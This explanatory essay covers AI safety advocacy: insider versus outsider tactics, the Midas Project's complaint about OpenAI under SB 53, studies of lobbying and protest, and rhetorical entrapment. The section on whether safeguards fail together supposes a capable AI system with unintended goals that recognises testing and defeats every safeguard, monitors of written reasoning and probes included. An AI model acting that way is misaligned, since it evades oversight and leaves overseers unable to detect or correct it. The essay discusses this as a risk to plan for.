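# Insider advocacy for AI safety through official and corporate channels

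## What insider advocacy is

Insider advocacy is the attempt to change an institution through its own channels, such as meetings, consultations, complaints, committees and staff roles, while outsider advocacy relies on external pressure such as protest, media campaigns and mass petitions. A case from February 2026 has elements of both. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own published safety plan required for a model with that level of cybersecurity risk. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to follow the safety plans they publish, so a breach of the plan would also have been a breach of the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had complied, called the plan's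 wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work on its own over long periods. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project compared a text OpenAI had written with what the company had done, and invoked an existing law, SB 53, that allows fines for the difference. Much AI safety advocacy works this way, and it depends on a few institutions. OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is the document in which such a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under it. SB 53 requires these frameworks to cover catastrophic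 risks, which it defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Governments have set up AI security institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Insiders and outsiders

The terms "insider" and "outsider" come from the study of British pressure groups. Marsh, Toke and colleagues, in *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups*, credit them to a 1978 working paper by the political scientist Wyn Grant. Grant sorted groups by how close they are to the government of the day. Ministers and civil servants routinely consult insider groups, such as the Confederation of British Industry, an employers' lobby. Outsider groups lack that access. Some want it but don't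 yet have the support or experience. Others have a cause or tactics that officials reject. A few stay out on principle, as Amnesty International does to protect its reputation for neutrality. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix De Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US gives a related reason for keeping AI companies at a distance, saying the climate movement learned from companies like Exxon not to trust an industry or let it set the narrative.

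A group can gain or lose insider status without changing itself. Charter 88, which campaigned for constitutional reform in Britain, was an outsider until Labour won the 1997 election.

Political scientists have criticised the typology for decades. Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin (1994), in *Interest Groups and Public Policy*, objected that it conflates a group's strategy, which the group chooses, with its status, which officials grant. A group can send in careful submissions for years without ever being consulted. Fraussen, Beyers and Donas, in *The Expanding Core and Varying Degrees of Insiderness*, argue that officials grant seats on advisory councils in exchange for expertise, economic power or political support. They studied the councils in Flanders, the northern region of Belgium, and found that many kinds of group had some access but traditional economic interests dominated an inner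 circle, which suggests that being an insider is a matter of degree. An AI safety charity has little economic power and usually few members, so it can offer mainly expertise.

Groups also mix their tactics. *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy*, by Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues, studied climate policymaking in Czechia, Finland, Ireland and Sweden and found that an organisation's type did not dictate its strategy. Greenpeace, for example, lobbies and demonstrates, while fossil fuel companies lobby and run media campaigns. The tactics of a group's collaborators, and of others with similar policy views, were a better guide to its own tactics than its type was.

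Grant and Greaves (2006), in *Pressure Politics*, call Greenpeace one of the few groups to have combined insider and outsider tactics successfully, and they partly credit its hierarchy, in which the Amsterdam headquarters takes strategic decisions. Grant reviewed the insider/outsider distinction in an earlier article, also called *Pressure Politics* (2004), conceding that changes in British politics had opened it to new criticisms but holding that it kept some validity. The simplest fix is to apply the labels to actions instead of organisations, so that a consultation response counts as insider advocacy and a march as outsider advocacy, whoever is behind them.

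### Four distinctions that come apart

The term "inside game" tends to suggest an advocate who works within the institution, speaks in private, deals with ministries instead of legislators, and is on good terms with everybody. These four traits often occur together, but they are separate, and in real cases an insider may have some without the others.

People inside a government can use public and hostile methods. In June 2004 Melanie Johnson, Britain's public health minister, leaked a document that named 27 food companies for refusing to make substantial cuts in salt. According to *Pressure Politics* (Grant, 2005), the health department wanted to keep up the pressure for a voluntary agreement, other departments thought the leak had damaged a slow process of persuasion, and the food industry was able to present itself as the injured party.

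Whether advocacy is public is also separate from which channel it uses. The Midas Project made its accusation publicly, but the accusation is based on a statute, and the attorney general is responsible for acting on it.

Insider advocates can work with a legislature as well as with the executive, the branch of government that carries out the law. The campaign group ControlAI, for example, has briefed more than 140 UK lawmakers. Fathers 4 Justice did the reverse, using outsider tactics to challenge how the law was applied. Its members climbed a crane near Tower Bridge and a balcony at Buckingham Palace in superhero costumes. The group objected to how the courts interpreted the Children Act 1989 and to the conduct of the official family court advisory service but, as Grant points out, not to the Act's wording.

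An outside organisation can also be cooperative. Greenpeace was an outsider to both the British chemical industry and the car industry, but it cooperated with one and confronted the other. In autumn 2004 it reached an agreement on hazardous chemicals with the chemical industry's trade association. Under the terms reported by Grant and Greaves, Greenpeace accepted that some of these chemicals should stay on the market where the benefits outweighed the risks, and the industry agreed to do more work on safer alternatives. The following year, 35 Greenpeace activists got into the Land Rover factory at Solihull and chained themselves to the production line.

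These distinctions matter when weighing evidence for an approach. For example, evidence that confidential briefings earn an official's trust is about privacy, and doesn't settle whether a safety researcher should take a job at a frontier developer.

### Holding an institution to its own words

The Midas Project's move against OpenAI has a close parallel in rural China. The political scientist Kevin O'Brien introduced the term "rightful resistance" in a 1996 article, and later developed it in a book with Lianjiang Li. It means open protest that accepts an authority's legitimacy and uses the authority's own laws, policies and rhetoric to demand better conduct. O’Brien and Li, in *Rightful Resistance in Rural China* (2006), give it four features. Rightful resistance

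- operates near the boundary of authorised channels,
- uses the rhetoric and commitments of the powerful to limit what the powerful do,
- depends on finding and exploiting divisions within the state,
- relies on support from the wider public.

One of their cases comes from a very poor village in Sheqi county, Henan. Local officials were charging thirty-seven fees, which together far exceeded a national limit of 5 percent of the village's net income per head. A group of villagers took the regulations to the county government. The prefecture, the next level up, had distributed those regulations itself, so the villagers' threat was clear without being stated. If the county turned them away, they would go to the prefecture and insist that it enforce the rules it had publicised.

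The parts of this method apply fairly easily to AI. A safety framework takes the place of the fee limit, and a state attorney general takes the place of the prefecture. The division that advocates can use may be between a company and its regulator, or between people inside the company. O'Brien (2013), in *Rightful resistance revisited*, thinks the method may still be effective in countries with secure rights and the rule of law, where citizens can try to make officials and business leaders "prisoners of their own rhetoric". Scholars of international relations describe a similar process called rhetorical entrapment, in which an actor is pushed to honour a public commitment because breaking it openly would damage the actor's credibility.

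It is hard to tell whether the people doing this believe in the authority they appeal to. In 1995 James Scott, the leading scholar of quiet peasant resistance, asked O'Brien whether rightful resisters were sincere or cynical. Nearly two decades later O'Brien still could not say, but guessed at a mixture of the two.

The method can only hold an institution to what it has already promised. Chinese villagers could challenge favouritism and coercion in the enforcement of birth control rules but not, according to O'Brien and Li, the policy itself. SB 53 has the same limitation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low minimum standard, since a company chooses its own safety plan, changes it as needed, and must only avoid violating it or lying about it. Quoting the plan therefore does little to help an advocate who thinks it is too weak.

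Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called the broader tactic accountability politics in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), their study of international campaign networks. After a government publicly endorses a principle, campaigners document and expose the gap between that principle and what the government does. In a well-known case, the Soviet Union agreed to human rights language in the Helsinki Accords of 1975, and dissidents then cited that language against the Soviet authorities. Accountability politics requires less than rightful resistance does, since a foreign campaigner can hold a government to its word without accepting its authority.

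Rightful resistance is public by definition. O'Brien and Li call it "invariably noisy, public, and open", and publicity helps it work because an official who ignores the rules in front of an audience risks looking like a hypocrite. Much insider work, by contrast, is confidential. An adviser who sends a minister a private memo, or an evaluator who reports a flaw to a developer under a confidentiality agreement, often gets a hearing because nobody else will read it. An adviser may cite the same sentence of a framework as a protester, but relies on trust rather than an audience, and is unlikely to be invited into another private exchange after publishing one. Confidential work also escapes criticism, so a bad memo can do damage that nobody outside the room notices or corrects.

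### The four positions

An advocate's position strongly affects how much they can see and how freely they can speak. AI safety advocates work from four positions.

Outside organisations include watchdogs such as the Midas Project, protest groups such as PauseAI US, and think tanks. They can speak freely, but they mostly see only what an institution has published or chosen to show them, which handicaps them in technical disputes. OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex partly on its internal experts' judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. An outside group can point out the weakness in such a defence but cannot rerun the company's internal assessment.

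Partial insiders have some access to an institution but are not full members of it. They include evaluators who test a model by agreement with its developer and outside experts on a company's advisory board. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer and have more access, including to some of its internal systems and staff. The developer usually sets the terms of access.

Employees of a developer see far more than outsiders do, and they can shape decisions before anyone outside has heard of them. Transformer credits safety-focused researchers at frontier developers with winning significant computing power for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. But those developers also pay the researchers and can dismiss them. Critics also worry that employing safety staff may make a developer look careful while it keeps building more powerful models just as fast,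 a problem they call "safetywashing".

Public officials work in ministries, regulators, legislative offices and AI security institutes. Their powers vary. A regulator may be able to fine a company, whereas UK AISI tests models and advises but cannot block a release. People also move between positions, and UK AISI got much of its early technical strength by recruiting from leading AI companies. Other countries then set up similar institutes. Transformer counts these institutes among the tangible results of the inside approach, along with the transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Trump administration rescinded that order.

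## Deciding between official channels and public pressure

An advocate in any of these positions has to choose between arguing for a request through the institution's own channels and using public pressure to try to make it harder to refuse. Advocates and political scientists have proposed conditions under which each approach should succeed, drawing more often on experience than on measurement.

Insider work should go best when only a few people make the decision, since an advocate can then get to know all of them. It should also suit technical questions, where officials lack knowledge they need and will trade access for it. Divided leadership helps, because somebody inside already wants what the advocate wants and is looking for arguments. Officials also have little reason to refuse a request they can grant without spending money or angering anybody.

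Public pressure should work better than official channels when the target is hostile and has no reason to meet with advocates. It also suits requests that would lose the target money or votes, since a good argument rarely persuades people to give up either. A strong opposing lobby is another reason to go public, because the lobby will usually win a contest over private access. For example, no safety charity is likely to outspend Leading the Future, which Transformer describes as a network of American campaign funds that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates.

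These conditions often favour different approaches. Frontier AI policy is technical, and in some countries a few officials control it, which favours insiders. But the companies that oppose strict rules are rich, and some of the advocates' demands, such as a halt to development, would be enormously expensive to meet.

### Lobbying in the European Union

The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from EU lawmaking. For *Lobbying strategies and success*, De Bruycker and Beyers (2018) interviewed more than 200 people who had worked on 78 policy proposals, analysed the media debates, and looked at which groups got what they wanted. They counted private contact with policymakers, such as meetings and emails, as inside lobbying, and anything aimed at a wider audience, from a press release to a demonstration, as outside lobbying.

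One example is the lobbying over a proposed directive on radioactive waste. In October 2010, Greenpeace activists climbed the flagpoles in front of the European Parliament, and dozens of volunteers handcuffed themselves and blocked members from entering. Greenpeace was also meeting privately with EU officials. Foratom, the nuclear industry's association, lobbied on the same proposal almost entirely through direct contact.

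Across the 78 proposals, neither approach was inherently more successful. Outside lobbying worked when the group's position had popular support in the media debate and when it had joined a coalition with other organised interests. This is a correlation, and groups choose their own tactics. A group that expects to win in public will go public, so part of the apparent benefit of publicity may come from already having a popular cause. The study is also weak evidence about disruptive protest, since it puts blockades and press releases in the same category.

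In *David and Goliath in Brussels*, De Bruycker (2016) recommends that groups with an unpopular position work behind the scenes. De Bruycker's separate analysis of 125 EU legislative cases from 2008 to 2010 found that media attention helped lobbyists only if they managed to present their position as in the public interest.

Business is a weaker opponent in this setting than its budgets suggest. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (*When and why does business lose*, 2015) collected the positions of more than 1,000 non-state actors on 70 legislative acts and found that business did worse overall than citizen groups. Business could still protect its interests when there was little conflict between interest groups or when the European Parliament had a restricted role. That complicates the advice to look for a small circle of decision-makers, because when a few officials settle a question quietly, a company's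 lobbyists can also brief them.

AI regulation seems to meet the popularity condition. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 72 percent of the public said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023. The coalition is harder to build because, as Transformer notes, little connects Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, residents protesting against a data centre, and researchers worried about superintelligence.

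### Private and public complaints in China

A field experiment in China comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022) studied 24,620 industrial plants that produce more than 75 percent of the country's industrial emissions. Monitors at each plant publish hourly readings, so anyone can see when the plant exceeds its legal limit. In 2019, more than 33 percent of the plants did.

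The researchers randomly assigned about a seventh of the plants to a control group, another seventh to public appeals and the rest to private appeals. From May to December 2020, volunteers recruited through environmental groups filed complaints about violations by plants in the two appeal groups, at most once a week for each plant. Public appeals were posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, that tagged the local environmental bureau. Private appeals used almost the same words but went to the regulator by direct message, official website or hotline, or to the plant itself by telephone.

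Private appeals reduced the rate of daily violations by about 24 percent compared with the control group, and public appeals by about 62 percent. Public appeals also lowered the average sulphur dioxide concentration in the plants' emissions by 12.2 percent, while private appeals had a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

To see whether visibility explained the difference, the team paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise got fewer than one on average. Regulators were 40 percent more likely to reply to the boosted posts and nearly 65 percent more likely to investigate on site. Local officials had told the researchers that a main aim of their work was preventing unrest over pollution, and that several bureau directors had lost their jobs because of such unrest. In the published version of the study,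 Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) conclude that public appeals seem to shift regulators' attention from economic growth to avoiding unrest.

Complaints about one plant might draw inspectors away from others and simply shift the pollution there. The team tested this by assigning 95 percent of plants to the complaint groups in some cities and 70 percent in others. They found no sign that more complaints about some plants made the rest worse.

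Complying with the request in this experiment would have cost most plants little, because almost all the large ones already owned the equipment they needed and were switching it off from time to time to save energy. The rule also set a numerical limit, and a public website showed when a plant exceeded it. The Midas Project had neither a numerical limit nor a public record of breaches to cite when it complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI could dispute whether the rule applied at all.

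The private appeals were also a poor test of insider advocacy at its best, because they came from strangers reading a script. An adviser whom an official has trusted for a year might do much better. Volunteers in both groups used complaint channels that the government had set up or approved, so the experiment compares public with private complaints, not insiders with outsiders. Still, it is good evidence that someone filing a formal complaint about a clear breach should do so publicly.

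### Radical flanks

Insiders often worry about how disruptive protest will affect them. Radical groups can change a moderate group's support or bargaining position, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. The effect may be positive if the moderates look reasonable by contrast, or negative if the whole movement starts to look unreasonable.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate. In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it organised peaceful marches and teach-ins, while others read that its activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The researchers separately varied the group's goal, which was either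 to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. All participants then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning.

The moderate group's average support score was 73.2 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it used peaceful ones. This effect is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, and the effect in the animal rights experiment was about the same size. The radical group itself lost support. The researchers note that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

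Only tactics, not a radical aim pursued peacefully, changed support for the moderates. This counts against the hope of some campaigners for a pause in AI development that their demand will make smaller ones look modest. PauseAI makes a far-reaching demand but forbids its members to do anything illegal, so these results suggest it would do little for moderate groups' popularity. However, the experiments measured public opinion, and a minister comparing two bills may think differently from a survey participant comparing two campaign groups.

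A larger experiment in France found no positive effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on a representative sample of 8,001 citizens, some of whom learned about a protest. The protests ranged from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. Support for a more moderate group did not rise.

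Smaller studies are similarly divided. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with 485 and 455 participants. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in one and lowered support for the radicals in the other. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma* describes six experiments in which extreme protest made people identify less with a movement. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, in which extreme tactics put people off the activists without reducing support for the wider cause.

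There is little evidence from real protests. According to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), polls before and after a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in Britain in 2022 found that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. Something else may have caused the rise, and the fund has an interest in the result because it pays for disruptive protest. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) find very little evidence from real events and consider flank effects an unsettled question.

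Their own study suggests that disruption is better at getting attention than at explaining a demand. Just Stop Oil got more British press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, and coverage of oil and gas licences, the subject of its main demand, tended to rise and fall with coverage of the group. But when the researchers surveyed 250 people in July 2023, 83 percent had heard of Just Stop Oil, while only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. Many AI safety proposals would be harder to explain than a ban on new drilling licences.

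Supporters of disruption also point to Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand government action on home insulation. Berglund and Hayes, in *Insulate Britain*, argued at the time that the group would probably be unpopular but effective, because annoyed drivers were unlikely to turn against insulating homes. In February 2022 the group announced that it had failed. Labour made insulation part of its core platform that April, and in November the Conservative government announced a £1 billion insulation scheme. Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* treats this as proof that disruptive protest works.

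Gas prices are a strong rival explanation. The research group ECIU's *Comment on Government insulation plans* noted that the state faced a cost of more than £20 billion to help households with energy bills that winter, and that high prices could last for years. Insulation was an obvious way to lower those bills, so the government had a reason to support it even without the protests. Social Change Lab, which researches protest, takes a position in between. It credits Insulate Britain with raising the profile of the issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes.

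In December 2025 the government announced that it would close the scheme and another insulation programme. According to Common Wealth's *A Plan for Places*, the National Audit Office had found that the programmes encouraged contractors to minimise costs, which led to substandard work. The protesters may have helped secure the money, but blocking a motorway could not settle how the insulation work should be inspected.

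### The argument among AI safety groups

AI safety groups disagree about which of these approaches fits their own case. In a post on the online forum LessWrong, Charbel, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), argues for briefing a few executive officials. About 70 percent of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters to individual policymakers. Charbel argues that the president dominates French politics, the EU has already passed the main AI law, and only two or three people in the French executive really matter for AI policy, so talking to them is a better use of a small staff's time than trying to persuade a parliament. International forums such as the G7 and the OECD are also mostly made up of executive officials, and the EU's AI Act depends on officials willing to issue fines.

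ControlAI concentrates on legislators and does so fairly openly. As Charbel describes it, the group's Direct Institutional Plan aims to force the executive to act by briefing enough members of parliament and building public pressure. One of the briefed members might also become a minister. Charbel thinks this makes sense in Britain, where prime ministers come from Parliament and backbenchers can sometimes push a government into legislation. There are also hundreds of MPs, so one bad meeting does little harm. By contrast, an adviser who annoys one of three key officials may lose the other two, because they all know each other.

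Charbel concedes that access to the executive branch is fragile, because it depends on who holds office and can end with an election. Support among legislators and the public takes longer to build but better survives a hostile government. CeSIA already faces government hostility abroad, and Charbel accepts that much of the centre's strategy will have to wait if the US government refuses to engage through the end of 2028.

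PauseAI and Social Change Lab want a mass movement. Social Change Lab argues that because AI develops quickly and unpredictably, social movements may be especially well placed to respond, by pressing companies and politicians for the caution the public already wants. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote its report, thinks many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US thinks a pause is broadly popular with Americans and that the group's job is to turn that popularity into action.

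The researcher and writer Anton Leicht argues against building such a movement. Leicht expects reductive slogans to dominate it and unworkable proposals to confuse the policy debate. Leicht also worries that the public will associate reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, has a similar concern about allying with broader anti-AI groups, and says the two sides can't agree on the facts about data centres' water use, for example.

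The experiments on radical flanks give only limited support to the worry about association. They mostly found that disruptive groups reduced support for themselves. They did not find that moderate groups lost support, although support for the policies fell in France. But opponents can create the association deliberately, as when the Conservative energy secretary Grant Shapps called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" during the row over drilling licences. The experiments did not test Leicht's other worry, about bad proposals.

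A mass movement also takes time. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined work on lawmakers with growing popular support. Campaigners formed their committee in 1787 and Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, but full abolition took roughly another three decades. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years can't wait that long. AI protests are also still small. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has said that people who really understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

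A different objection to insiders is that they can ask only for what is already within the Overton window, the range of ideas that a politician can safely support. One of CeSIA's main measures of success is how often official documents cite its recommendations, but Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI argues that this measures the wrong thing. Officials cite language they were already comfortable with, so a high count may show that politics has shaped CeSIA's requests rather than the reverse.

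Charbel takes this seriously but replies that modest requests can pass. Mandatory incident reporting, for example, could realistically become law and would be much better than nothing, yet outsiders sometimes neglect such requests while campaigning for a moratorium. Charbel also suspects that raising awareness matters less than it used to, since recent events involving AI have alerted people more effectively than any open letter. It may still matter for biological risks and loss of control, because people have become more worried about cyberattacks but not yet about those risks.

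Even so, CeSIA's private work depends on public opinion. An early draft of Charbel's post claimed that the general public has no power, but Charbel has since dropped the crude form of that claim. Charbel notes that child safety dominates the AI agenda in several countries mostly because voters care about it. CeSIA also commissioned a poll in which French respondents favoured "red lines" for AI by nine to one. It uses the result to assure political advisers that they can safely back the idea, and a poll like that lets an insider ask for more.

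### Whether safeguards fail together

Charbel suggests that a technical disagreement underlies much of this argument. Insiders generally believe in defence in depth, which means combining many imperfect safeguards, such as model evaluations, audits, incident reporting and liability rules, so that one catches what another misses. Outsiders tend to think that the safeguards share the same weaknesses and that AI development needs a more fundamental change.

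A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on this. Suppose there are five safeguards, and each fails 20 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or 0.032 percent.

Now add a 5 percent chance of a single cause that defeats all of them at once. In the other 95 percent of cases the safeguards fail independently, as before, so the total is

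0.05 + (0.95 × 0.00032) ≈ 0.0503, or about 5 percent.

The risk is now more than 150 times higher, yet each safeguard's own failure rate has risen only from 20 to 24 percent. Testing the safeguards one at a time could easily miss the problem.

The same invented figures show when another safeguard is worth having:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% common cause |
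|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 5.03% |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 5.01% |

When safeguards can fail from a common cause, the second safeguard still cuts the risk by almost two thirds, but the sixth barely reduces it. Halving the chance of the common cause would lower the risk with five safeguards to about 2.5 percent. The insider's case for adding modest measures is therefore strongest where few exist, and the outsider's case gets stronger as more are added.

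The common cause of failure that worries people most is a highly capable AI system with goals its developers did not intend. If it could plan far ahead and recognise when people were testing it, it might use those abilities to get past every safeguard. Charbel thinks that governance measures are fairly independent even so, because an audit regime, a deployment threshold and a liability rule would tend to fail for different reasons. The independence of technical safeguards is more doubtful. Some researchers whom Charbel respects think that monitoring a model's written reasoning and reading its internal activity with probes are likely to fail together. That would also weaken the governance measures, which partly depend on technical tools to catch problems.

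Charbel's best defence of adding safeguards is that some of them produce evidence. A monitor that catches an AI system misbehaving could create the political will for stronger measures, including those outsiders want. But that works only if the system doesn't defeat the monitor as well. Nobody knows the chance of a common cause of failure, and in the example with five safeguards, such a cause accounts for most of the risk once its chance exceeds about 0.03 percent.

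### Choosing an approach

The evidence for these conditions is uneven, and for some of them it amounts to one practitioner's experience.

| Situation | What to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few officials decide, and they want technical help | Brief them privately | Charbel's experience in France; no controlled test |
| An institution is clearly breaking a rule, and complying is cheap | File an official complaint in public | Strong for Chinese factories (Buntaine and colleagues); untested for AI |
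| The position is popular and other groups will join in | Go public as a coalition | Correlations across 78 EU proposals (De Bruycker and Beyers) |
| The position is unpopular | Work behind the scenes | EU lobbying research (De Bruycker) |
| Industry is winning a quiet argument | Bring in more groups and the legislature | 70 EU acts (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall) |
| The government is hostile | Build support among legislators and the public | Mostly argument; slow |
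| Nobody is paying attention, and a group is considering disruption | Expect attention and personal unpopularity; don't count on helping moderates | Conflicting experiments (Simpson and colleagues; *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*) |

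## Finding a commitment the institution can be held to

The public complaints about Chinese factories worked partly because anyone could compare a legal limit with an hourly reading. Few outside rules bind AI companies that tightly, so advocates mostly have to rely on the companies' own promises. Some of those promises are precise enough to support a complaint, but many aren't.

### How rhetorical entrapment works

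The best-known study of rhetorical entrapment is about the European Union. In *The Community Trap* (2001), the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig set out to explain why the EU opened membership talks with five formerly communist countries in March 1998, although most of its members were reluctant at first.

Most members had self-interested reasons to resist enlargement. In the early 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany among the twelve members wanted an early, firm promise of membership. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose farm and regional subsidies to poorer newcomers, and France feared that the newcomers would side with Germany. The applicants had little bargaining power, because the EU accounted for 40 to 65 percent of most applicants' trade, while they accounted for at most about 5 percent of its members' external trade. At first they got only association agreements,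 which is roughly what that imbalance would suggest. The agreements protected Western farming, textiles and steel, and described membership as the applicants' goal but not the Community's.

But the members had already committed themselves in public. Their founding treaty allowed "any European state" to apply, and during the Cold War their leaders regularly spoke of a united continent. They risked nothing by saying this while half the continent could not apply.

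After 1989 the applicants framed their demand in the same terms, as a "return to Europe". They and their allies then exposed the gap between what the members said and what they did. Hungary's foreign minister pointed out that the Community had let in Spain and Portugal for political reasons and pushed economic problems into the background. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, complained about governments that made fine speeches on Sunday and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

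A government that openly refused would now seem never to have meant what it had said before. According to an adviser's memoirs, President Mitterrand of France found this position morally awkward. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that supported their hopes of joining, and Hungary's prime minister said publicly that he trusted Mitterrand's word.

Supporters of enlargement also asked for a little at a time. The Commission exceeded its instructions by slipping a line about accession into the draft association agreements, and no government formally objected. In 1992 it gave EU leaders a report that treated accession almost as settled. A year later the leaders agreed that the associated countries would become members. Each step required little of the governments at the time but made the next one harder to refuse.

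According to Schimmelfennig, the reluctant governments stopped opposing enlargement in public without changing their minds, and fought over the details instead. Governments endorsed the goal at summits with hardly any discussion, but minor trade concessions were very hard to negotiate. An advocate who entraps an AI company should similarly expect it to agree quickly that dangerous models need safeguards, then argue at length about which models are dangerous.

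### What entrapment needs

The target must have already endorsed the standard in public, and the standard must be clear, since a vague one is easy to reinterpret. The target must also care what observers think. A credible messenger helps too. Opponents of EU enlargement could suspect Britain of wanting to dilute the union, but they couldn't easily suspect Germany of that, and nobody could question the democratic credentials of the Czech president, Václav Havel.

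The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Schimmelfennig relied on public statements and acknowledged having no direct evidence that worries about credibility had influenced the governments. The main predicted effect of entrapment is that opponents go quiet, which they could also do for many other reasons.

Later evidence for the theory is mixed. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, debate how well it still holds. One of them, Ulrich Sedelmeier, examined eleven episodes in which a member vetoed a step towards EU or NATO enlargement, and judged that four contradicted the theory. Greece, for example, blocked North Macedonia for years over the country's name, and Slovenia held up Croatia's negotiations over a sea border. Both were democracies that, according to the theory, should have felt the embarrassment.

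Schimmelfennig replied that formal vetoes are rare and give an incomplete picture, but accepted that the mechanism has limits. Governments under strong pressure at home are harder to shame in Brussels. Leaders who no longer care about Western approval, possibly including Hungary's Viktor Orbán and Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, can't be shamed by losing it.

An advocate should work out whose approval an AI company wants, such as the researchers it hopes to recruit, the businesses that buy its products, or the officials who could regulate it. If a company used a safety promise to attract researchers, those researchers can embarrass it by quoting the promise back. A campaign group whose approval the company never sought will probably need to reach one of these audiences first.

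### The Soviet dissidents and the Helsinki Final Act

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 looked like a poor basis for a campaign. It was a political pledge by the United States, Canada and nearly every European state, and was neither a treaty nor legally binding (American Diplomacy, 2014). The Soviet bloc valued it mainly because it recognised Europe's post-war borders. Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, said the Soviets could write the Act's humanitarian provisions in Swahili for all the difference they would make (Pap, 2025, *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*).

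In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov announced the founding of a group in Moscow to assist the implementation of the Helsinki Accords in the USSR. The name was a form of rightful resistance, since it presented the members as helping the state keep its word. They gathered and checked reports of abuses, then sent them to the press and the governments that had signed the Accords. According to *Moscow Helsinki Group*, a history published by the Ukrainian human rights organisation KHPG, the group issued 196 documents in six years. Activists in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia soon set up their own groups.

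The Soviet authorities then destroyed the group. Before it existed, KGB chief Yuri Andropov had told the leadership that they would have to keep jailing dissidents whatever foreigners thought, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2016). Orlov got seven years in labour camps followed by five in exile. KHPG names eleven members whom the authorities arrested and convicted between 1977 and 1981, and seven who left the country under pressure. The group disbanded in autumn 1982, when only three members remained free in the USSR and one of them, aged 75, was facing trial. In 1985 the CIA judged that the Soviet state had effectively repressed open human rights activity.

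The strategy would have looked like a failure that year. But Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that the Final Act gave opposition movements across the Eastern bloc a common platform, weakened one-party rule, and so contributed significantly to the revolutions of 1989. In 1990 a Russian court accepted the group's view of itself and annulled Orlov's conviction. It found that the letters behind the conviction had criticised officials for breaking human rights agreements, which was not a crime.

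Other writers give Helsinki less credit. Edward Lucas, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks the Soviet system's own economic, political and moral weaknesses destroyed it. Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark, in *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe*, object to the idea that human rights simply spread from West to East. Socialist governments had promoted their own account of human rights for decades, and their citizens used that account against them. If so, advocates may do well to look for language an institution developed itself, as well as pledges it signed to please outsiders.

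The security services' records suggest that money mattered too. Pap describes research by the historian Douglas Selvage, who found that the KGB and the East German Stasi could crush dissent at home but not the international network behind it. Its Western members kept lobbying, and the Communist governments needed Western economic help and arms control agreements.

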